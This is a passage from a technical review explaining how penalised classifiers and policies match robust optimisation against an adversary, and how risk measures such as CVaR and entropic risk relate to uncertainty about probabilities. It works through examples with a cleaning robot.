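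But a shared budget gives each example little protection. A budget of 0.2 spread evenly over forty examples allows a shift of only 0.005 in each. A new camera that shifts every measurement by 0.2 in the same direction produces a total shift of 8, far outside the set that the penalty covers. A designer would expect this kind of shift when the robot moves from an office to a factory.

Most SVMs penalise the *squared* norm, λ‖w‖², rather than the norm itself. Both forms lead to the same classifiers, but with the squared norm, the budget that corresponds to a given λ is 2λ‖w‖, which depends on the trained weights. If λ = 0.02 and the trained weights are (3, 4), the classifier is robust to a total shift of 0.2, which the designer could not have known before training.

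The usual penalty also treats shifts in all directions as equally likely to matter, which is rarely true of raw measurements. If one feature is an object's weight in grams and the other is its length in metres, a shift of 0.2 is negligible for weight but large for length. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is why rescaling features to similar variances before training often improves predictions.

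### Moving a whole distribution

The same reasoning applies when the uncertain object is the probability distribution that produced the data. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the training data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) derives penalised classifiers from such sets, with ε as the weight of the penalty and the dual norm as its form. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) proves that the penalised and worst-case problems are exactly equivalent for SVMs and for logistic regression, a classifier that estimates the probability of each label. This equivalence requires that the adversary can move inputs but cannot change their labels.

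This version does not need the data to be inseparable, because the adversary can now split an example's probability and move only part of it. In the earlier example, with a margin of 1.2, weights of norm 5 and an average budget of 0.2, moving all the probability by 0.2 produces a loss of 0.8. If the adversary instead moves a fraction p by 0.2/p and leaves the rest in place, the average loss is 1.0 − 0.2p. This is 0.998 when p is 1 per cent, and it approaches the full penalty of 1.0 as p shrinks. But that 1 per cent has to move 20 units, possibly to a combination of features that no real object has. The exact match therefore relies on inputs that may be physically impossible, and if the designer rules them out, the penalty again overstates the worst case.

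*Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) gives the general rule that the size of the penalty is the radius of the uncertainty set multiplied by the rate at which the loss can grow. It traces exact results of this kind back to El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), who showed that least-squares fitting against a worst-case error in the inputs is equivalent to adding a standard penalty on the size of the weights. Later work found an uncertainty set that yields the lasso, a popular penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

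These exact results depend on a linear score, for which a shift has the same effect wherever it starts. For smooth non-linear functions, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) finds only an asymptotic equivalence, and the matching penalty is on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data, which measures how steeply the loss changes as the input changes. The gradient predicts the effect of a small shift well, but can be wrong about a large one. If the loss is x², its slope at x = 1 is 2, so the gradient predicts a rise of 0.2 for a shift of 0.1, close to the true 0.21. For a shift of 1 it predicts a rise of 2, while the true rise is 3. Here the penalty understates the worst case, which is more dangerous than overstating it. An ordinary penalty on the weights of a neural network does not have this gradient form.

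*On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) adds objectives for which the equivalence is exact, including one that averages only the amount by which losses exceed a threshold. It also shows that the equivalence does not extend to losses in general.

### Reweighting the records

An adversary can also leave every input where it is and change how often each one occurs. Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives*, studied this case. Training normally gives each of n records the weight 1/n. Their adversary picks other weights $p_i$, which must be non-negative, add up to one and satisfy $\tfrac12\sum_i(np_i-1)^2\le\rho$. This limits a measure of difference between distributions called the chi-square divergence, and ρ is the budget. If $z_i$ is the loss on record i, the worst-case average is

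$$\bar z + \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(z)},$$

provided that the losses vary enough in relation to the budget. The mean loss $\bar z$ is what ordinary training minimises, and the second term penalises the spread of the losses.

The formula follows from writing each weight as 1/n plus a change $u_i$. The changes must add up to zero, so they raise the average loss by $\sum_i u_i(z_i-\bar z)$. For a fixed total size of the changes, this sum is largest when each $u_i$ is proportional to $z_i-\bar z$, which gives the square root above. The adversary therefore moves weight towards records with high losses, and it can raise the average loss more when the losses are more unequal.

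Suppose four records have losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4, with mean 1 and variance 3. With ρ = 1.5, the adversary gives the fourth record a weight of 0.625 and each of the others 0.125, for an average loss of 2.5, which matches the formula. If the losses are instead 0, 4, 4 and 4, the mean is 3 and the variance is still 3, so the formula gives 4.5, but no weighted average can exceed the largest loss. Reaching 4.5 would require a negative weight on the first record, which is not allowed, so the true worst case is 4. Namkoong and Duchi prove that for bounded losses the formula is exact with high probability once there are enough records relative to the budget and the variance, and that otherwise its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

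The worst-case form is also easier to minimise. Adding a variance penalty directly can create many local minima where training gets stuck, even when the original loss has none. The worst case is a maximum over weighted averages of the original losses, so if each loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the worst case is convex too.

In one experiment, Namkoong and Duchi predicted whether an HIV enzyme would cut a given protein fragment, using 6,590 examples of which about a fifth were positive. Compared with ordinary training under the same limit on the weights, the largest budget in their table lowered the test error on the rare positive class from 18.8 to 14.7 per cent. The error on the common class barely changed, from 3.2 to 3.3 per cent. The average logistic loss, which ordinary training minimises as a stand-in for errors, nearly doubled, but the designer presumably cares about the errors themselves.

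In a second experiment, too large a budget made the classifier's labels for the rarest topic much less reliable. The task was to assign topics to some 800,000 Reuters news articles, of which about 15 per cent belonged to that topic, economics. Ordinary training found 67.5 per cent of the economics articles, and 89.0 per cent of its economics labels were right. With a budget of ρ = 100,000, these figures were 76.8 and 86.6 per cent, a trade-off many users would accept. With ρ = 1,000,000, the classifier found about 80 per cent of the economics articles, but only 74.8 per cent of its economics labels were right.

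### Wrong rewards and wrong transitions

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows that a penalty on a policy in a Markov decision process can also be interpreted as planning for an adversary, but only for errors in the rewards. This doesn't obviously follow from the result for classifiers, because a classifier makes one decision at a time, while an error in a Markov decision process can affect everything that follows. In the paper's general setup, the adversary picks both rewards and transition probabilities from a set around the nominal model, separately for each state. Without a restriction like this last one, finding the best policy can be computationally intractable.

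Suppose first that the transitions are known, but that the vector of rewards for the actions in state $s$ may differ from the nominal one by a vector of length at most $\alpha_r$. Let $\pi_s$ be the vector of probabilities with which the policy chooses each action. The expected reward is the sum of the rewards weighted by these probabilities, so the argument for the linear classifier applies here too, and the worst-case expected reward is $\alpha_r\lVert\pi_s\rVert$ below the nominal one. This norm is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for one that splits its choices evenly between two. If two actions have nominal rewards of 5 and 4.8 and $\alpha_r$ is 1, always choosing the better one guarantees 4.0, while an even split guarantees 4.19. Mixing helps because the adversary has to spread its limited change across both rewards.

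The penalties commonly used on policies fit this picture less well. For the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy departs from a reference policy, Derman and colleagues derive an uncertainty set in which the worst-case reward for an action falls by the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. The reward falls by 0.69 for an action that the policy takes twice as often as the reference policy, and it rises for an action that the policy takes less often, even in the worst case. For the entropy bonus, which encourages random choice, the set contains only increases in reward. Both sets also change whenever the policy changes. The equivalence is mathematically correct, but these sets are hard to interpret as descriptions of the errors a reward estimate might contain.

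If the transition probabilities can be wrong as well, by a vector of length at most $\alpha_P$ in each state, the full penalty becomes

$$\lVert\pi_s\rVert\,\big(\alpha_r+\gamma\,\alpha_P\lVert v\rVert\big).$$

Here γ is the discount factor and v is the *value function*, which gives the expected discounted return from each state. The extra term depends on v because ending up in the wrong state reduces the return only if that state has a lower value than the intended one. A penalty that depends only on the policy cannot account for this. The method is called "twice regularised" because the penalty depends on both the policy and the values.

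The extra term penalises policies more than necessary, because the set of errors it guards against includes some that make the probabilities no longer add up to one. Suppose there are four states, each worth 10. Errors in the transition probabilities are then harmless, because it makes no difference where the robot goes next. But $\lVert v\rVert$ is 20, and with γ = 0.9 and $\alpha_P$ = 0.01 the formula still deducts 0.18 at every step from a policy that always takes the same action. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, notes that a later method by Kumar and others restricts the set to valid probabilities, which makes the policies less conservative but requires more computation.

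The guarantee also covers only small errors when the horizon is long. The convergence proof for planning requires $\alpha_P$ to be at most roughly $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|S|})$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. For 100 states and $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is about 0.001. A robot that has mopped the parquet floor only four times could easily be wrong about its success rate by 20 percentage points, which makes the error vector almost 300 times as long as the limit allows.

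The equivalence saves a great deal of computing time. In a maze of 25 squares, the penalised calculation and an explicit search for the worst case assigned the same values to a fixed policy, but the calculation took 0.02 seconds and the search took 54.8. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and 98 to 119 seconds with the search. Ordinary planning took 0.01 seconds.

Those runs test the formula and its speed. To find out whether the penalty helps when the model is wrong, Derman and colleagues trained a simulated rover on a 100-square grid where every move succeeded, then tested it with a growing chance that a move would go in a random direction. The penalised and explicitly robust methods performed similarly, and the change reduced their performance less than it did that of ordinary training.

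They then used neural networks on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm, and driving an underpowered car up a hill. They trained each method five times under one set of physical conditions and then varied quantities such as gravity. Both protected methods generally coped better than ordinary training, and when the physics changed abruptly mid-run, their lead grew with the size of the change. However, changing the pole's mass affected all three methods about equally. On the car task with altered gravity, the penalised method also beat the explicitly robust one, though they would have tied if they were exactly equivalent. The penalised method had already done better on that task in training, and it only estimated the norm of the value function from samples, so its lead there probably has other causes.

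### From "equivalent to robust" to "safe"

The case for reading these results as evidence of safety draws on Xu and colleagues, who use their theorem to explain why penalised classifiers do well on new data. They treat each test input as a shifted copy of a training input with the same label. As the training set grows, almost every test input has such a match within any chosen distance, so protection against small shifts also limits the loss on the test data. The argument doesn't use the usual measures of model complexity, but like the guarantees of learning theory, it holds only if the training and test data come from the same distribution.

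A proof of equivalence also does not change the mistakes that an existing classifier makes. The designer learns from it which errors the penalty covers, and many serious errors are not covered. If office staff labelled coffee cups as rubbish in the training data, the robot will throw cups away, and no shift in the measured features represents that mistake. In Dietterich's insect classifier, an adversary who reweights the records cannot produce a leaf, because the records contain none. An adversary who moves inputs could turn an insect image into a leaf image, but the label would still be one of the 54 insect groups.

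An SVM with a kernel first maps each input into another space. The theorem concerns shifts in that space, so the protection may not extend to shifts in the original inputs. Xu and colleagues construct a kernel that treats any two different inputs as completely unlike each other, however similar they are. The resulting classifier has the usual penalty and can fit its training data almost perfectly, but it gives the same answer for every input outside that data, so its test error stays at 50 per cent whatever the penalty weight. Common kernels avoid this problem because small changes in the input remain small after the mapping.

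An adversary without limits can corrupt the data until they carry no information, as Ginodi observes in *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2010). The equivalence does not determine what the limit should be. For sampling error, a designer can choose ρ, which sets the limit, to match a desired level of confidence, as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Namkoong and Duchi show that, for bounded losses, the true average loss exceeds the worst-case value by at most a small term, with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast as ρ grows.

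For shifts in the inputs, Xu and colleagues suggest setting c to the expected total shift, or to a level that the total shift has, say, a 95 per cent chance of staying below. They also propose splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and measuring the distance between them. All of these methods need some knowledge of the disturbance, and two halves of the office data, like validation data, give no information about a factory.

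## What risk-sensitive objectives measure

Penalties on weights or policies guard against errors in data, rewards or transition probabilities. Risk-sensitive objectives start from the problem that chance can produce a bad outcome even when the model is correct. In Dietterich's example of managing an endangered species, a policy's expected reward can be good even though the species goes extinct 25 per cent of the time.

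Suppose the cleaning robot has two plans. Plan A takes a short route past a vase. It returns 10 points with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 7. Plan B takes a longer route and always returns 6. A robot that maximises expected return picks plan A. A *risk measure* turns the whole distribution of a plan's return X into a single score, and with some of these scores the robot picks plan B instead. (Many authors work with costs rather than returns, which reverses the signs.)

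### Variance and exponential utility

A simple correction subtracts a multiple β of the variance from the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[X]-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

Plan A has a variance of 81, so it scores 7 − 81β and beats plan B only if β is below about 0.012.

Unusually good outcomes increase variance just as bad ones do. Suppose plan B came with a one-in-ten chance of finding 30 bonus points. Its mean would rise to 9 and its variance to 81, so with β = 0.05 its score would fall from 6 to 4.95, and the robot would prefer the plan without the bonus. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, construct a similar case, in which a robot prefers a controller that never does better than the alternative and sometimes does worse. One remedy is to replace variance with the standard semi-deviation, which measures only shortfalls below the mean. Subtracting it from the mean with a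 weight of 1 gives plan B a score of 6.15 with the bonus, slightly higher than its score of 6 without it.

*Exponential utility* gives each return the value $-e^{-\beta X}$, which falls steeply for large losses and levels off for large gains. Converting the average utility back into points gives the *entropic risk*:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta X}\big].$$

This is the guaranteed return that the robot would value as much as the plan. For small β it is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, and as β grows it approaches the worst possible return. Plan A scores 6.56 at β = 0.01, −0.68 at β = 0.1 and −17.7 at β = 1. It scores higher than plan B only when β is below about 0.021.

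A bonus never lowers this score, but at high β it hardly raises it. At β = 1, plan A would still score −17.7 if its good outcome brought 1,000 points instead of 10. The score also depends on the units. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten and leaves β at 0.01, plan A scores −6.8 and plan B scores 60, so the robot switches plans although nothing in the office has changed. This can be reasonable if the stakes have really risen, but a designer who only wanted finer units would also have to divide β by ten.

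### Value at risk and CVaR

*Value at risk* (VaR) at level α is a quantile, the return that a plan falls short of with probability at most α. For plan A, it is −20 at levels below 0.1 and 10 at levels above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, it is 10 under the definition in Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, and −20 under the one in Gagne and Dayan (2021), *Two steps to risk sensitivity*.

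VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are. At α = 0.2, plan A scores 10 and beats plan B, and it would still score 10 if the penalty for breaking the vase were 20 million points. In one of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, a robot using VaR chooses a plan with a one-in-five chance of a cost of ten billion over a plan whose cost never exceeds 3, because the first plan's VaR is 1.99 and the second's is 2. VaR is better suited to yes-or-no events, such as whether a robot collides with something, because a limit on the probability of a collision is a limit on VaR.

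CVaR averages the worst α share of outcomes, so it does depend on the size of the losses. Its general formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\max_{z}\Big\{z-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,z-X)\big]\Big\},$$

where z is a threshold and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. The VaR at the same level is a threshold that achieves the maximum. Textbooks often define CVaR as the average of all returns below the VaR, but this only works for continuous distributions. At α = 0.2, the only return of plan A below its VaR is −20, while its worst fifth of evenings consists of equal shares of broken vases and successes, with an average of −5.

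For α of at least 0.1, the CVaR of plan A is 10 − 3/α. This gives −20 at α = 0.1, −5 at 0.2, 4 at 0.5 and 7, the mean, at 1. Plan A has a higher CVaR than plan B only if α is above 0.75, so even a designer who averages over the worst half of evenings will choose plan B.

CVaR ignores every outcome outside the worst α share. At α = 0.1, raising the good outcome of plan A to 1,000 points leaves its score at −20. Dietterich illustrates the resulting trade-off with two distributions of returns. Under the original policy, most returns are high, but there is a long tail of low returns, and the worst tenth averages 3.06. The policy that maximises CVaR at 0.1 raises this average to 3.94 but gives up a significant amount of reward at the upper end. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the low returns represent, which the distributions don't show.

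### Rules for a sensible risk measure

In 1999, Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four axioms for financial risk measures and called the measures that satisfy them *coherent*. Majumdar and Pavone apply the axioms to robots by imagining an agency that demands a deposit to cover whatever damage a robot may cause. For returns, the axioms are:

- *Monotonicity*: a plan that returns at least as much as another in every circumstance must not score lower.
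- *Translation invariance*: a guaranteed extra 5 points raises the score by 5.
- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling every return doubles the score.
- *Subadditivity* of risk: two plans run together score at least as well as the sum of their separate scores, since one may do well when the other does badly.

VaR breaks the last rule. Suppose two robots in separate buildings each follow plan A, and their accidents are independent. At α = 0.15, VaR is 10 for each robot but −10 for the pair, because the chance that at least one breaks a vase is 19 per cent, which is more than α. CVaR is −10 for each robot and −12 for the pair, which is better than the sum of −20. Majumdar and Pavone report that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervision, replaced VaR with CVaR in its market-risk guidelines in 2014.

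*Entropic value at risk* is a coherent measure based on the entropic risk. Hau and colleagues define it by dividing the expectation in the entropic formula by α and choosing the β that gives the highest score, so its value no longer depends on the units. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) lists both it and CVaR as coherent. The two can differ a lot at the same level. At α = 0.5, plan A has a CVaR of 4 but an entropic value at risk of about −7.3.

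| Risk measure | Plan A beats plan B when | Coherence axioms it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | always | none |
| Mean minus β × variance | β is below 0.012 | monotonicity, homogeneity, subadditivity |
| Entropic risk | β is below 0.021 | homogeneity, subadditivity |
| Value at risk | α is above 0.1 | subadditivity |
| CVaR | α is above 0.75 | none |
| Entropic value at risk | α is above 0.994 | none |
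| Worst case | never | none |

Majumdar and Pavone's table also lists mean-variance as failing translation invariance, but this looks like a slip, since adding a constant to every return shifts the mean by that constant and doesn't change the variance.

Majumdar and Pavone add two more axioms. Plans with the same distribution of returns must get the same score, and combining two plans that always do well or badly together must bring no benefit. Any measure that satisfies all six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, but the axioms don't determine which levels to use. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from how people judge risk in the same application. They also doubt that subadditivity applies to low-level control. A humanoid robot can't keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target as two separate tasks, so it is unclear what the risk of each task alone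 would mean.

### Chance, ambiguity and misspecification

All of these scores take the 10 per cent chance of breaking the vase as known. Decision theorists call this kind of chance *risk* and distinguish it from *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty about which of several models is right. *Misspecification* is the possibility that every model under consideration is wrong.

Daniel Ellsberg illustrated ambiguity in 1961 with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents explains both preferences, because the urn would have to hold fewer than 50 balls of each colour but 100 in total.

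Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989 for a rule that allows this preference. It is robust optimisation with a set Q of possible models as the uncertainty set:

$$\max_{\text{plans}}\ \min_{q\in Q}\ \mathbb{E}_q[u(X)],$$

where u is the utility of a return. With utility measured in points, plan A has a mean of 10 − 30p if it breaks the vase with probability p. If the designer knows only that p lies between 5 and 12 per cent, the worst mean is 6.4 and plan A still wins. If p could be as high as 20 per cent, the worst mean is 4 and plan B wins. This *maxmin* rule is cautious about the choice of model, but within each model it takes the ordinary average.

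It also assumes that the right model is somewhere in Q. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop this assumption. They treat the models in Q as useful simplifications and also consider other distributions p, at a charge that grows with their distance from the nearest model in Q. In a version that Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed, a plan's value is

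$$\min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(X)]+\lambda\,\min_{q\in Q}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)\Big\}.$$

A small λ means a strong fear of misspecification. As λ grows without limit, leaving Q becomes too expensive and the maxmin rule returns.

Suppose Q contains failure rates of 5 and 12 per cent and λ is 50. Plan A reaches its minimum at a failure rate of about 20 per cent, where its mean is 4.0 and the penalty for moving from 12 to 20 per cent adds 1.3, for a total of 5.3. The designer therefore chooses plan B, although plan A has the higher mean under both models in Q.

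The protection doesn't cover unknown unknowns that every model in Q rules out. The KL divergence is infinite if p allows an outcome that q rules out, so minimising over p can make a broken vase more likely but can't introduce a fall down the stairs if no model in Q includes stairs. Other distances allow new outcomes, but Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that there may be little of value to say about the decision if the set of possible misspecifications is very large.

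Specialists have also confused ambiguity with misspecification. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent separate doubts about the *prior* (the probabilities assigned to the models) from doubts about each model's predictions. They show that two well-known sets of axioms inspired by their earlier work on misspecified models actually describe doubts about the prior.

### The same measure over outcomes or over models

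CVaR is an operation on a distribution, and a designer can apply it to the distribution of outcomes or to a distribution over models. To apply it over models, the designer computes the mean return under each model and then averages the worst α share of those means. Here are the results for plan A at α = 0.1, with three different states of knowledge about its failure rate:

| Failure rate | CVaR over outcomes | CVaR over models | Average return over many evenings |
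|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 10 per cent | −20 | 7 | about 7 |
| 8 or 12 per cent, equally likely | −20 | 6.4 | about 7.6 or 6.4 |
| 0 or 20 per cent, equally likely | −20 | 4 | about 10 or 4 |

CVaR over outcomes is the same in every row because the total chance of a broken vase on a single evening is always 10 per cent. CVaR over models selects plan A in the first two rows and plan B in the last. For a single evening the difference between the rows hardly matters, but a policy usually runs many times. Over a thousand evenings the accidents average out, whereas a wrong failure rate affects every evening in the same way. CVaR over models protects against that error but gives no special weight to the broken vase. A designer who worries about both needs to specify how much caution to apply to each.

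Some applications mix sensitivity to risk with aversion to ambiguity. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a task with drifting reward probabilities, using a model that applies CVaR to each person's uncertainty about those probabilities. They call the result risk sensitivity but note that it also captures aversion to ambiguity. The model fitted the choices of 40.2 per cent of participants better than a model based on averages did, even after a correction for its extra parameters. Reluctance to try less familiar options partly explained what had looked like slow learning or a habit of repeating earlier choices.

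### Risk of the total return and risk at each step

An evening's cleaning has many steps, so the designer must also decide when to apply the risk measure. A *static* risk measure scores the total return once, from the starting state. A *nested* one works backwards from the last step, and at each step it scores the immediate reward plus the risk score already computed for the steps that follow.

With a static measure, the robot may later reject its own plan, which is called *time inconsistency*. Suppose nine evenings in ten are easy and return 20 points. On the tenth the lift is broken, and the robot must choose between plans A and B. At the start of the evening, with α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes is exactly the case of the broken lift, so the robot compares the plans' ordinary means in that case, 7 for A and 6 for B, and intends to follow A. When it finds the lift broken, it applies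 CVaR at 0.1 again. Plan A now scores −20 and plan B scores 6, so the robot switches to B, even though its original plan already allowed for a broken lift. Gagne and Dayan give an example with the same structure, in which a plan scores 0.7 against its alternative's 0 at the start, but −2 against 0 later.

The robot could commit itself to its first plan. On finding the lift broken, it would then in effect raise α from 0.1 to 1, because every outcome that follows a broken lift is already in the worst tenth, which CVaR averages. This gives the best CVaR from the starting point, but an observer who arrives at the broken lift will see the robot take a one-in-ten chance of breaking a vase to gain one point on average.

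Nested CVaR avoids the conflict because the robot scores the later choice the same way before and after reaching it. In the example, it plans on B from the start and keeps to that plan. But the caution compounds. Using α = 0.1 at four successive steps can give full weight to an outcome with a probability of one in 10,000. Gagne and Dayan construct a problem in which a nested agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, add that a nested score need not correspond to the lower tail of the total return, which makes it harder to interpret.

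Gagne and Dayan compared the approaches in a small grid where an agent gains 3 for reaching a goal, loses 2 for quitting and loses 15 for falling into lava. At α = 0.18, an agent that committed to its first plan headed for the goal even from squares next to the lava. An agent that applied CVaR afresh in every state set out for the goal but turned back if an error moved it closer to the lava. The nested agent quit immediately. The value of α therefore doesn't determine how cautious an agent will be unless the designer also specifies when it applies.

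The mean and the worst case are consistent over time. So is the entropic risk with a fixed β and no discounting, because averaging exponentials in stages gives the same result as averaging them all at once.

Static CVaR is also harder to optimise because the best action may depend on what has happened so far. For a fixed threshold z, maximising CVaR means minimising the average shortfall below z. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the robot has no points yet. Plan A has an average shortfall of 3 and plan B has an average shortfall of 4, so plan A is better. If the robot has already earned 5 points, it needs only 5 more. Plan A then has an average shortfall of 2.5 and plan B has none, so plan B is better. The usual remedy, which Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published in 2011, adds the running total to the state. Muni and colleagues keep this idea but spread the learning signal over the steps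 instead of delivering it only at the end, as the earlier version did.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed a popular alternative that tracks the current risk level instead of the running total. Hau and colleagues proved that it can select a suboptimal policy however finely it divides the risk levels. The algorithm picks the best action separately for every way of dividing the risk among the next states, whereas a real policy must fix its actions before the worst division is known. The score it computes can therefore exceed what any policy achieves. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to this gap between a policy's computed value and its true CVaR.

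The error affects several later algorithms. Gagne and Dayan used the same method for their committed agent in the grid, so the agent's route may not be exactly optimal. The decomposition still gives the correct CVaR for a policy fixed in advance. The counterexample also does not affect Chow and colleagues' other main result, that CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary who changes the transition probabilities within a budget.

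## Why aversion to risk protects against wrong probabilities

Giving bad outcomes extra weight has the same effect as assuming that they are more likely than the model predicts. A risk-sensitive objective can therefore protect against wrong probabilities even if its designer only meant to guard against bad luck. The dual form of CVaR makes this equivalence exact and gives the size of the error that each α covers.

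### CVaR as a limit on each probability

Suppose a plan returns $x_i$ with probability $p_i$ under the nominal model. An adversary replaces these probabilities with new ones, $q_i$, and may multiply each original probability by at most 1/α. The lowest expected return it can cause is the CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_q\Big\{\sum_i q_i x_i \;:\; 0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\ \sum_i q_i=1\Big\}.$$

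The adversary's best attack multiplies the probability of the worst outcome by 1/α, then does the same for the next worst, and stops when the new probabilities add up to one. The outcomes it has reweighted had a total original probability of α, so the new mean is the average of the worst α share of outcomes. The adversary can't lower the mean further, because the worst outcomes are already at their limit and any probability it takes from them has to go to something better.

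Plan A returns 10 points with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and plan B always returns 6. At α = 0.5 the adversary may double the chance of failure to 0.2, which lowers plan A's mean from 7 to 4. The two plans tie when plan A fails 13.3 per cent of the time, or 4/3 of the nominal rate, and the adversary can reach that rate at α = 0.75. A designer who switches to plan B at this level loses one point per evening on average if the model is right, and gains on average if the true failure rate is more than 4/3 of the model's estimate.

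The limit applies to the ratio of the true probability to the modelled one. At α = 0.5, the protection covers a failure rate of up to 20 per cent if the modelled rate is 10 per cent, but only up to 0.2 per cent if the modelled rate is 0.1 per cent. Rare events leave few records, so their estimated probabilities often have the largest relative errors, and a moderate α gives little protection against them.

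An α set only low enough to guard against bad luck won't also guard against a wrong model. Suppose the designer cares about the worst fifth of evenings. Under the nominal model, plan A's CVaR at α = 0.2 is −5. If the true failure rate is 20 per cent, the vase breaks on every evening in the worst fifth, and the true CVaR is −20. To protect the average of the worst fifth against a doubled failure rate, the designer has to halve α and use CVaR at 0.1, which gives −20 under the nominal model. In general, the designer has to divide α by the factor by which the model might understate the probability of bad outcomes. Chow and colleagues present CVaR as a single framework for variable costs and model errors, which is fair as long as the designer sets α low enough to cover both.

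### Entropic risk as a charge for each change

The entropic risk corresponds to an adversary that may change the probabilities as much as it likes but pays for the change. The charge is the KL divergence between the new distribution q and the nominal one p, divided by β:

$$-\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-\beta X}\big]=\min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[X]+\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)\Big\}.$$

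This is Hansen and Sargent's rule for misspecified models with a single model in the set and λ = 1/β. The worst distribution, q\*, multiplies each $p_i$ by $e^{-\beta x_i}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For any q, writing out the KL divergence shows that the expression in brackets equals the left-hand side plus $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert q^*)/\beta$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are equal, so the minimum is at q\*.

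The two outcomes of plan A are 30 points apart, so the adversary multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{30\beta}$. At β = 0.021, this raises the failure rate from 10 to about 17 per cent. The mean falls to 4.8, and the penalty for changing the probabilities adds 1.2, giving a total of 6, the same as plan B.

The size of the loss affects the two adversaries differently. If the penalty for breaking the vase were 200 points instead of 20, the adversary behind the entropic risk would raise the failure rate to about 90 per cent at the same β. With CVaR at α = 0.5, the rate would still double. The entropic risk therefore protects most against the errors that would cause the largest losses, but the amount of protection changes whenever the designer rescales the rewards.

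Entropic value at risk replaces the penalty with a fixed limit. In Hau and colleagues' formulation, the KL divergence may not exceed −ln α. At α = 0.5, the adversary can raise plan A's failure rate to 58 per cent, compared with 20 per cent under CVaR, so plan A scores −7.3 under entropic value at risk and 4 under CVaR. Every change that CVaR allows also satisfies the KL limit, so at the same α entropic value at risk is always at least as cautious.

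Both equivalences extend to sequences of decisions. In *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, Osogami (2012) proved that optimising expected exponential utility in an MDP is equivalent to optimising the worst-case mean when an adversary can change the model's parameters subject to a KL penalty. It makes no difference whether the penalty applies once to the whole run or separately at each step, because the KL divergence between two distributions over runs is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. For CVaR, the choice between whole-run and per-step treatment makes a large difference.

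### One budget for a whole run

Chow and colleagues give the adversary one budget for a whole run of T steps. At step t it multiplies the probability of moving from state $x_{t-1}$ to state $x_t$ by a factor $\delta_t(x_t|x_{t-1})$. The new probabilities of leaving each state must still add up to one, and along every possible run the factors must satisfy

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t(x_t|x_{t-1})\le\eta,$$

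where η, at least 1, is the budget. Their Proposition 1 states that the worst expected total the adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the total at α = 1/η. With α = 0.125 the budget is 8, so the adversary can double the probabilities of three transitions on a run or multiply one of them by eight.

The proof applies the dual form of CVaR to whole runs instead of single outcomes. A run's nominal probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the attack multiplies it by the product of the factors on those transitions. This combined multiplier lies between 0 and η, and the new probabilities of all the runs still add up to one, as the dual form requires.

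One step of the proof assumes that the adversary can produce any multiplier for a run by choosing suitable factors for its steps. This is true if each factor may depend on everything that has happened so far, but the proposition's notation lets the factors depend only on the current state and the next one. Suppose the robot cleans two rooms, has an even chance of losing a point in each, and passes through the same corridor in between. The CVaR of the total at α = 0.75 is −1.33. If the adversary's factors after the corridor cannot depend on the result in the first room, it can only lower the mean to −1.17. CVaR is still a valid bound against this adversary, but a slightly pessimistic one.

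Nested risk measures apply the same measure afresh at every step. Osogami had earlier proved that, for a class of coherent measures, optimising the nested score is equivalent to planning against an adversary with a separate limit at each step. With nested CVaR, the adversary gets a new budget of 1/α each time. Chow and colleagues call this very conservative because the worst can happen at every step. Their own adversary has to divide one budget over the whole run.

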